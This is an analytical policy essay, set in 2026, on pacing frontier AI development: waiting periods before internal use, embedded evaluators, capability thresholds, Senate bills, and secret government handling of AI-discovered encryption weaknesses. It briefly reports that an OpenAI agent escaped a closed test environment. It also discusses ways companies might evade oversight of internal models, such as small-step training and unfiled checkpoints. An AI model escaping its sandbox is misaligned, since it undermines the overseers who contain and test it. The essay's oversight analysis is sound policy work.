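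*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law built on five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. Outside evaluators embedded in a company, with continuing access to its models and records, would check whether its safety practices worked as described. A waiting period would delay the use of each new model in AI research. Finally, the law would set capability thresholds that a model could not pass unless its safety and security had improved to match.

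The case for embedded evaluators rests on Amodei's admission in the September essay that, although Anthropic's published risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator with roughly the access of an employee can look for what the company left out. In *Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Parekh (2026) notes that this arrangement resembles bank supervision. Anthropic has already tried a version of it with METR, but heavily redacted the published assessment. Redaction may be tolerable in a public report, but if an evaluator's findings determined whether a company could use its model, the evaluator would need the right to show all of them to the agency in charge.

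The waiting period is the most original part. It would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a "qualified agency" could extend it substantially. During that time, nobody could use a model significantly more capable than its predecessors to improve future frontier models. Other uses would remain legal, so a company could still use the model for security work or even sell it.

If a company released its model after 30 days, engineers at a rival could use it as a coding assistant for their own AI research before the developer's staff were allowed to. The rule would therefore have to restrict every frontier company's use of other companies' models as well as its own.

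Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases, training runs and internal deployments that pose "an unacceptable risk to the public". He says officials should have to follow a well-defined process, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This condition reflects his own company's experience, since in June the Commerce Department cut off two Anthropic models by private letter, without a hearing.

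Decisions to delay or block a model would be difficult even with a fair process. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the power to block, but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector can check compliance with a cap using meters and invoices, without judging whether a particular model is dangerous.

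### What Anthropic has done without a law

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company can use the model for safety and security research immediately. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and investors, and reports that he may lengthen Anthropic's wait later.

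The company also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company used the time to protect model weights and improve alignment, and staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

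Forecasters expected the six-week delay to one training run to slow AI progress less than the 14-day wait, which applies to every new model. In Lifland's modelling, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if research continues in the meantime, though he suspects this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait while AI took over its own development, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

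### OpenAI's limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, gives much less detail than Amodei does. It proposes two principles, quoted by Downes (2026). The first is "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans. The second is that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass each successive threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

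Altman and Brockman base the first principle on more than the usual worry that models will misbehave. They write that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On this view, a model could pass every safety test and still be too capable for people to control.

The second principle puts the burden of proof on the company. Under a power to block, the company can go ahead unless officials establish that a model is too dangerous, which they may lack the time or evidence to do. Under OpenAI's principle, the company could not go ahead if evidence were missing. This matters a great deal for internal models, because the company holds nearly all the evidence about them.

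To decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. Developers compute it from the probability that the model gave to each successive token (a word or part of a word) in a sample:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ )

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*th one. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

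One advantage of perplexity for internal models is that a developer can calculate it for any checkpoint long before a product exists. But it misses much of what makes an agent useful. Two models with the same perplexity can perform very differently if one has had further training on long tasks or has better tools. Scores also depend on the sample of text and how a model divides it into tokens, so a regulator would have to standardize both. A perplexity threshold might limit the size and quality of the base model while companies kept improving what they built on top of it.

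OpenAI's proposed limits should in principle cover internal use, because they concern what a model can do, not who can buy it. However, as Constantin points out, the memo does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman and Brockman suggest only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Downes, a Canadian researcher on education and technology, reads the whole proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That reading is too harsh on the second principle, which would be demanding if anyone enforced it, but it is fair on the first until someone sets a numerical limit.

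### The Senate draft

The most serious attempt in Congress to let the government block models came from three senators: Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not published a text when the terms leaked in September. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) relied mainly on Senate aides and a lobbyist involved in the talks.

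The draft would create a "duty of care", legally requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the senators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps. That would make Commerce the natural department to issue a block, but the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would hold or who would run the tests.

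Court review would answer one complaint about the June letter to Anthropic, but courts are slow compared with AI development. If a case took six months, the best models' time horizons would have roughly tripled by the time of the ruling, on METR's trend. A company that won might get permission to release a model that was already obsolete. If the company could release the model during the case, a government victory might come too late, especially if the company had published the weights. The law would therefore need to set a short deadline for the judge and specify whether the company could release the model before the ruling.

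As reported, the power to block covers only release. The duty of care applies to product design, and a model that a company keeps for its own researchers is arguably not a product. The draft would also override state AI laws. A broad override could replace the duties in California and New York to assess the risks of internal use with a federal law that did not mention internal use. Amodei opposes such an exchange and wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

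On 10 September the senators seemed close to agreement, and *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that they might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether a bipartisan bill could appear before the November elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

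### Other bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. It is one of the four sets of rules that Kwon and Casper compared. Companies that deployed an advanced model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day, but a model would not have to pass the tests to be deployed. Because the fines apply only to released models, a developer could keep using an untested one for research.

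In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, announced a framework for "catastrophic" risks from AI. It is a policy statement that no agency could act on until Congress made it law. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported it alongside a House Democrat's draft law that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue the developers. Its summary of Cantwell's plan mentions neither a rule on internal use nor an agency that would decide. The House draft would leave decisions to the courts. In principle, people could sue over an accident with an internal model as well as a released one, but only after someone had been harmed.

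Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, would ban superintelligence. To work, the ban would have to apply inside companies, where models exist before anyone can buy them. It would also need a definition of superintelligence and an agency or court to apply it, preferably before a company had finished training the model. That body might have to classify a model that was far better than any mathematician at proofs but worse than an ordinary manager at running an office. OpenAI's proposal faces the same difficulty, but a mistake would matter more under a ban because it would make the whole model illegal.

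Another senator, the Republican John Kennedy, planned a bill for an AI "kill switch". Shutting down a model that is already running is useful in an emergency, but it would come later than any of the other controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in mid-September that Congress had no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill, Sanders's ban or a safety bill from Hawley. The November elections have since changed who would take the bills up again in the new Congress. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift and notes growing calls for restrictions.

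### Why a gate at release leaves the cycle running

If the government permanently forbids a company to release a model, the company's researchers can still use it to build a second model, and use the second to build a third. Blocking the release of all three would make the public safer from misuse, but recursive self-improvement would continue. It might speed up for a while, because the chips that would have served customers would be free for experiments. Lost revenue would eventually slow the company, unless investors were willing to pay for research alone.

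Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, but it waits only 14 days before allowing their use in research. After that, a model it considers unfit for general release can help build the next one.

Release is still the right point to guard against some dangers. Cruz has spoken of biological and nuclear threats, where the main worry is that a member of the public will ask a model for help. An inspector can test for that at release without being based inside the company. A rule that applies at release is also easier to enforce, because customers notice a new product.

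A waiting period before internal use would directly slow the cycle in which a company uses each model to help build the next. In the earlier example, the company finishes a model on day 0, lets its staff use it from day 7 and releases it to the public on day 90. With a 75-day wait, the midpoint of Amodei's range, its researchers could first use the model on day 75. With a 90-day wait, they would get it on the same day as the public, so the company would lose its head start in using the model for research.

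### Generations per year

The simplest way to estimate how much a 75-day pause would slow the cycle is to treat each generation as a period of building followed by a pause. This assumes that a company needs its newest model to build the next one, does no useful work on a successor during the pause, and always takes the same time to build a model. The number of generations a year is then 365 divided by the sum of the building time and the pause, both in days.

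| Time to build each model | No pause | 14-day pause | 75-day pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| Close to zero | No fixed limit | 26 | 4.9 |

The pause cuts the number of generations by 38% when building takes 120 days and by 56% when it takes 60. Its effect grows as development speeds up, because waiting becomes a larger share of the cycle. Even if AI could build its successor in an afternoon, a company would complete fewer than five generations a year. Amodei compares the pause to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and the comparison works best here, because the pause limits the pace however fast building becomes. With building that fast, a 14-day pause would allow about 26 generations a year, which would barely limit development.

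During a 75-day pause, a company's researchers would keep working, starting on the next model with the best one they were allowed to use. If each model takes 60 days to build and work is continuous, the company still produces six models a year. But for the first 15 days of each project, its researchers have to use a model three generations behind the one they are building, and for the remaining 45 days, one two generations behind. Without the pause, they would have used the immediate predecessor throughout. With 120-day projects, they would use the model before the predecessor for 75 days and the predecessor itself for the last 45. The pause then reduces how much each model helps in building the next, and lengthens building times only to the extent that the older models are worse at research.

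Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland got similar results for slightly different milestones. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide ranges, and he generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

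Four months is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped in September to gain by slowing down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day promise almost too small to discuss. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, assuming that none of the waiting overlaps with building. The AI Futures Project has considered a much longer wait, under which companies could do AI research only with models at least nine months old.

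### Inspectors and secret use

A rule on internal use requires someone to check compliance, because it covers what thousands of employees and agents do on private servers, whereas a company can comply with a release gate by not selling anything. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests checking with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to a model's weights would change it. The company would send an auditor the hash of each new checkpoint, then wait a fixed number of days before using that checkpoint for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and perhaps rise to 90. The auditor would not need a copy of the weights, so the process would not give thieves another target. An inspector could later compute the hash of a model running on the company's servers and look up when its wait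 had begun.

annawang's rule is stricter than Amodei's and easier to enforce. Amodei would forbid only research that makes future models more capable, so an inspector would have to judge why an employee had used the model. That would be difficult because a program that speeds up safety tests may also speed up training. Under annawang's rule, any use outside safety testing would be a violation. The drawback is that a company could not use the model to fix its own security flaws during the wait, unless an auditor approved the use of one named checkpoint to respond to an emergency.

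Companies might also try to avoid the rule by improving their models in small steps, none large enough to count as a significant advance. Under annawang's scheme, each new model is compared with the last one that completed its wait, so the small steps would add up. A company could keep training a model during the wait, so work could continue, but the filings would be less informative. An inspector would have to know which checkpoints the staff were using.

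Hashes prove when a company filed a model, but they do not reveal a model that it never filed. To find one, embedded evaluators would need records of everything running on the company's chips, its agents' permissions and its contracts for rented computing. Large-scale use would be difficult to hide, because tens of thousands of agents need a lot of computing power and many employees would notice them. Small-scale use would be easier to hide. A researcher could ask a model awaiting clearance for one good idea about training, or use its answers to train an older model that had already been cleared, and neither would show up much in a computing bill. Inspectors could probably stop a company from using a forbidden model to run its research, but they could not stop every leak of ideas from it.

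This still puts a government in a much better position than a release gate would, since research use would be legal under a release gate. But it requires giving outsiders permanent access to a company's most valuable secrets.

### Whether the rules would protect large companies

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He wrote that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when those labs sell a single family of models. He thinks such a system could not work for the many small custom models businesses are now making.

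Sacks's objection about custom models mostly doesn't apply to Amodei's proposal, which would cover only companies at or near the frontier. A business that adapts a small model for its invoices would not need an embedded evaluator. VandeHei and Allen reply that small models can be dangerous too, particularly when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. That may be true, but it weakens Amodei's case for exempting small models and makes Sacks's objection relevant again.

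Sacks's argument is stronger for companies that want to reach the frontier, because a start-up would face the full cost of audits just as it became a serious competitor. A government could reduce that cost to start-ups by paying for the evaluators itself or by charging companies according to revenue.

The waiting period has nearly the opposite effect from the audits. It hurts the leading company most, because the leader has the best model to hold back and followers can use the pause to catch up. A company trying only to protect its position would ask for expensive paperwork but not a pause. The waiting period would hurt Anthropic whenever it was ahead, though the company's motives may still be mixed.

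Liability is another test of the charge, because a company that wanted regulation to protect it would want the courts to treat compliance as a defence. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that following the new law should not shield companies from lawsuits when they fail to take reasonable care.

### Competition with China

Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. Critics of any delay make the same argument against his proposal. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, or about four months, it would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. The 14-day wait would use up between a tenth and a fifth.

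The comparison probably overstates the loss. Chinese developers learn from American models, including by training on their outputs, so slower US progress would also slow them somewhat. Amodei also proposes slowing China directly, with three bills to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If they worked, the United States could pause for longer without losing more ground to China, but that would depend on how well the controls were enforced.

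Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, which the US cannot get without an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China kept racing, he would resume research as slowly as the US could without losing. This is more consistent than Amodei's position if the risks are as large as Lifland believes. It is also a much bigger gamble, because the US would give up part of its lead before knowing whether China would respond.

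The White House agreed in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, has endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Neither the hotline nor the pact would let one country check whether another had waited 60 days before using a model.

### The September accord

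If the leading companies already want limits, they could agree on them without waiting for Congress. They tried this on 29 September, when they signed a "morally binding" accord at the White House. Amodei calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and says it advocates industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators, but the signatories monitor their own compliance.

The accord may still have done some good. Employees can hold their managers to a public promise, and Amodei believes that companies copy one another's safety practices when job candidates ask about them. But the accord gives no official the power to stop a training run, and it does not bind companies that did not sign. Safe Superintelligence, whose whole plan is to build in private, was not among the six signatories.

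Competition is the larger problem. OpenAI says that its September pause in training and testing its most capable models, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, came "at a real competitive cost". When a company pauses alone, its rivals catch up, and it cannot see whether they are pausing too. Anthropic's 14-day wait has the same weakness, since Amodei calls it an experiment and the company could end it at any time. He does not think voluntary measures can solve this, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

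## The encryption findings of late 2026 and the costs of secrecy

In the autumn of 2026, the US government apparently got three leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to stop one kind of research without relying on any law. The companies had privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption, and the administration asked them to pause the work. Most people learned of this in early December through official warnings, company statements and leaks. Officials had found out early what unreleased models could do, which is the goal of most proposals for government access, but very few people could judge what officials then did with the information.

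### Two separate findings

Most secure connections on the internet begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers set up a shared secret over a line that others can read. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. The most common methods are RSA, based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography, based on a problem about points on a curve. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so NIST has approved "post-quantum" standards built on different mathematics. Several of these use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

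On 30 November Anthropic published the finding about the newer standards. Its unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack lattice problems. VandeHei and Allen noted that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), Anthropic wrote that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". NIST assessed the work and remained confident in its standards.

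Most details of the finding about older encryption remain secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics, so organisations will have to replace the affected methods rather than patch them. The companies wrote that the post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses, that the public faces no immediate threat, and that the findings are unrelated to the lattice papers. They have not named the affected methods, published their own techniques or given exact dates of discovery.

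Outsiders have tried to work out which methods are at risk, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the best-informed guesses. The cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's guidance that the secret may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that someone had broken P-256, a curve used across much of the internet. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. The NSA's guidance fits the elliptic-curve theory somewhat better. The agency told operators of classified systems to remove several unapproved methods but accepted 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, which would be strange advice if it expected RSA of that size to fail soon.

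Even if Schneier's source is right, the attack may be impractical, because cryptographers call an algorithm "broken" when someone finds an attack substantially faster than the best one known before. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps. An attack that took 2^100 steps would count as a break, yet a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to finish it. At 2^80 steps, the same machine would need two weeks. The public does not know where on this scale the new findings fall. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said no evidence has emerged that anyone has used AI to crack modern encryption.

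### The request to pause

In a statement on 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office confirmed that American companies had reported discoveries to the government affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

The evidence for the request to pause comes from anonymous sources. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies and the administration had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work and finish it. The administration asked for a pause, but VandeHei could not establish whether every company agreed.

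The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report based on two unnamed people, is more specific. It says that, at the NSA's request, Anthropic has held back such research since October and Google nearly stopped its own in November. It says OpenAI paused too. Anthropic's publication of the lattice results on 30 November is consistent with this, because the company could have finished that work earlier.

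OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has come closest to confirming the account. He told a podcast that encryption was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported on 8 December that the NSA disputed the reports. The same day, DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, noted that the agency had not said whether it asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The NSA could truthfully deny slowing AI in general even if it had asked for a halt in one narrow field. The request probably did happen, since several news organisations reported it and Altman defended the government's role.

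Executive Order 14409 gives officials no power to demand such a pause. The companies had brought the matter to the government themselves, and officials had no inspectors to check on those that agreed to stop.

The NSA is now considering firmer rules and, according to Reuters, has shown companies drafts that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, limit what commercial users can do with AI in this area, and give the agency a "first look" at significant findings. The rules are not in force, and Reuters could not determine whether they would be binding or who would enforce them. A clearance requirement would have some of the same effect as the June restrictions on foreign staff, since foreign nationals rarely qualify.

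*AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts in and outside the industry said such controls would harm national security. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have already adopted part of the policy. They are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The best available AI may therefore refuse to help an academic test a cipher.

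### Other models that officials may have held back

VandeHei also claimed that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

He named no models, dates or sources. He attributed the rejections to the administration as a whole, so he may have been counting the limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the June export controls. Neither is evidence that the NSA quietly delayed a model. Nor is the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI attributed to its own tests.

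The claim that officials held back AI models is plausible but unconfirmed. It appears to conflict with the NSA's denial that it is slowing AI, though delaying one model by a few weeks would hardly slow the whole field. VandeHei approved of how officials had behaved, calling it "smart, proactive thinking", but his readers cannot judge it because they do not know which models officials held back or why.

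### What secrecy gained and what it cost

The case for secrecy was good at first, because publishing the methods would have handed them to every foreign intelligence service before anyone had replaced the affected encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that know most about the weaknesses, had time to plan and now intend to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedules. The government had planned to move much more slowly. Trump's June order on the subject gave federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, until 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 for everything else.

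But others lost time. The Canadian cryptographer Michele Mosca has expressed the problem as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the years it takes to replace the old encryption, and *z* the years until an attack becomes practical. Data is at risk if

*x* + *y* > *z*

because spies can record encrypted traffic now and read it later. The NSA warned that adversaries are already doing this. Suppose a hospital must keep records private for ten years, needs four years to replace its encryption, and faces a practical attack in eight. Everything it sends over the next four years has to stay secret until somewhere between year 10 and year 14, but spies could start reading it in year 8. If officials wait two months before warning the hospital, *y* grows by two months, and so does the stock of exposed records.

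Secrecy about the method can lengthen *z*, so it helps on balance if it delays attackers more than it delays defenders. Whether it does depends largely on how easily others can make the same discovery. At least two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a capable foreign laboratory could too. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser similarly wrote in early December that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from reaching the same results.

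In October, officials could have warned people to hurry without revealing any method. But even a vague warning contains clues. Within about two days of the NSA's advisory, Valsorda had a theory about the affected curves. An earlier warning would have sent foreign cryptographers looking in roughly the right place, but it would also have reached companies that were about to buy equipment. The NSA advised that buying hardware without quantum-resistant protection could mean costly replacements later. A small manufacturer that signed a contract for such hardware in November did so without a fact that its larger suppliers may have known.

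The eventual warnings were badly coordinated. Anthropic published the lattice results on a Monday and the NSA issued its advisory that Wednesday, so many people thought the two findings were the same. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was. Bitcoin plunged, and shares in security companies soared. By Saturday an official was assuring the public that "Bank accounts are not being drained".

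NIST, which sets the civilian encryption standards, could have calmed people with a clear explanation. Its one statement, posted late on 3 December, named no algorithms and did not appear to address the secret findings. Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, worries that organisations will now rush a change they should have planned over years and accidentally take important systems offline.

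### Who could have challenged a wrong decision

Officials could have erred by waiting too long to warn the public or by stopping research that defenders needed. The most serious possibility is that the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and had kept them secret for its own use. Soghoian raises this possibility but does not claim that it happened, and he points out that only people with access to classified information can say. Breaking codes is part of the agency's job, so it has a strong interest in other countries continuing to use weak ones.

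The US government has secretly tried to weaken encryption before. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), written for a US technology-policy think tank, gives the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 revealed that the NSA's efforts included influencing a NIST standard, and NIST later withdrew the generator.

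The companies knew enough to object in 2026, but they also had models awaiting release and remembered how the Commerce Department had treated Anthropic in June. They had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, so their reassurance on 5 December was not independent evidence. A company can ask a judge to overturn a formal order, but an informal request leaves little to appeal against, and a company that agrees to one has no reason to try.

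CAISI also knew, but it had stopped publishing reports on American models and could not overrule the NSA. As Soghoian understands it, outside cryptographers who learned the details had to promise secrecy, and would risk losing access to the most important event in their field if they spoke. Britain had some information by 3 December, when its officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed and saw "no immediate threat", according to a Register article quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). This partly corroborates the discovery from outside the US government, but it does not establish when Britain learned of it or whether British experts had tested it. VandeHei's account does not mention any briefing to Congress.

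The government makes a related decision through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh whether to report a software flaw for repair or keep it for spying. Soghoian thinks the process is biased towards secrecy and doubts that it applies to attacks on the mathematics of encryption. It was also designed for flaws that the government holds, but in this case the companies held the discovery and officials were deciding what the companies should do next.

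### Congress and the inspectors general

The House and Senate intelligence committees exist to examine secret decisions, and they can do so thoroughly. Senate committee staff reviewed more than six million pages of agency records for a study of the CIA's detention and interrogation programme. In December 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages that contradicted much of what the CIA had told Congress. But the study took more than five years, and it began after the programme had largely ended. If a committee took even one year to review a delayed model, the company would have replaced the model long before the review was finished.

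A quicker briefing can still leave members unable to judge a decision. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the intelligence committee's senior Democrat, attended a secret briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance and was not allowed to consult his staff. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not fully evaluate the programme. The mathematics of elliptic curves would be at least as hard for a senator to assess alone. The committees would need cleared cryptographers and AI researchers on their own staff, with permission to question the companies directly.

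Inspectors general work inside the departments they investigate and can demand documents that outsiders would never see. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general publicly reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's secret applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The court that approved each application had relied on the FBI to describe the evidence. Officials outside the NSA similarly depend on the agency to tell them how dangerous an encryption finding is.

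That report appeared three years after the first application. An inspector general can only recommend changes, and presidents can dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025. The NSA's inspector general can examine the NSA, and the Commerce Department's can examine CAISI, but the White House has no inspector general, and none has general authority over an AI company. At least two of these offices would have to cooperate to reconstruct the autumn's decisions, and their account would still be incomplete.

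### Publishing later, or publishing less

Cryptographers have received a request like the NSA's before. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the US government's standard cipher. In 1974 IBM's researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers by comparing how small changes in a message alter the encrypted result. They made DES resistant to it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the technique secret. Two academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered it around 1990.

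The secrecy protected users of DES for about 16 years. It also meant that designers elsewhere kept proposing ciphers that the technique could break, including the Japanese cipher FEAL. Nobody had set a date for publication, so the technique stayed secret until someone else discovered it.

A disclosure deadline avoids that problem. Google's security researchers usually give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details, with some extra time for users to install the repair. Anthropic followed a version of this practice with the lattice results, which it showed to the government and to an emergency panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, before releasing them. Ninety days is far too short to replace the encryption in banks, cars and power stations, but a law could set a longer period and require officials to justify each extension to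 someone outside the NSA. The proposed "first look" would be much less worrying with such a deadline, because without one the NSA could see every important discovery first and keep it secret indefinitely.

Delayed publication suits records about internal models even better than it suits encryption findings. If unreleased models are about two months ahead of public ones, rivals would gain little from a six-month-old account of what a model could do. Officials could disclose the date they tested the model, how long they asked the company to wait, and why. Training methods and security weaknesses would have to stay secret for longer, because they remain useful to a competitor or a thief.

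For matters too sensitive to release even then, the government can publish a summary. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that would have let the government hold a spare key to people's communications. Its cipher, Skipjack, was classified, so officials let five outside cryptographers study it and report publicly. They found no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Their judgement held up, but only by a small margin. Within a year of the NSA declassifying Skipjack in 1998, researchers broke a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling. The public report had given readers no way to see how small the margin was.

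It also dealt only with the cipher. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the system around it, an episode Castro cites as an argument for open research. A 16-bit checksum was supposed to guarantee the government's access, but a user could get past it with about 65,000 guesses. Blaze found this because he had a working device to experiment on, which outsiders do not have with an unreleased AI model.

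The joint statement of 2 December was also a public summary, but a poor one, because the agencies gave their conclusion without naming any algorithm or describing how they had reached it. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who studies cryptography, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare", so readers had few earlier ones to compare it with. Simple counts would help, and the government already publishes some for the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. It reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but not how many it had kept secret, which is the figure critics most wanted. An annual count of the unreleased models that officials had asked companies to delay, change or withdraw would settle much of the doubt about VandeHei's report without identifying the models.

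### Sharing with allied testers

An ally can check a secret result without making it public. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute already test models together, as they did for Kimi K3, and their staff can repeat each other's work. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also coordinate public warnings through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. The NSA lists a joint call to action by the five countries' cyber agencies in June 2026.

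Intelligence partners may be too similar to the NSA to challenge it much. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre belongs to GCHQ, which, like the NSA, both protects communications and intercepts them. If the NSA wanted to keep a weakness secret in order to exploit it, GCHQ might well want the same. The AI Security Institute is a better candidate because it is part of a civilian department and does not collect intelligence. However, it has no right to see American models, and the US government could use export controls to cut off its access, as the episode in June showed.

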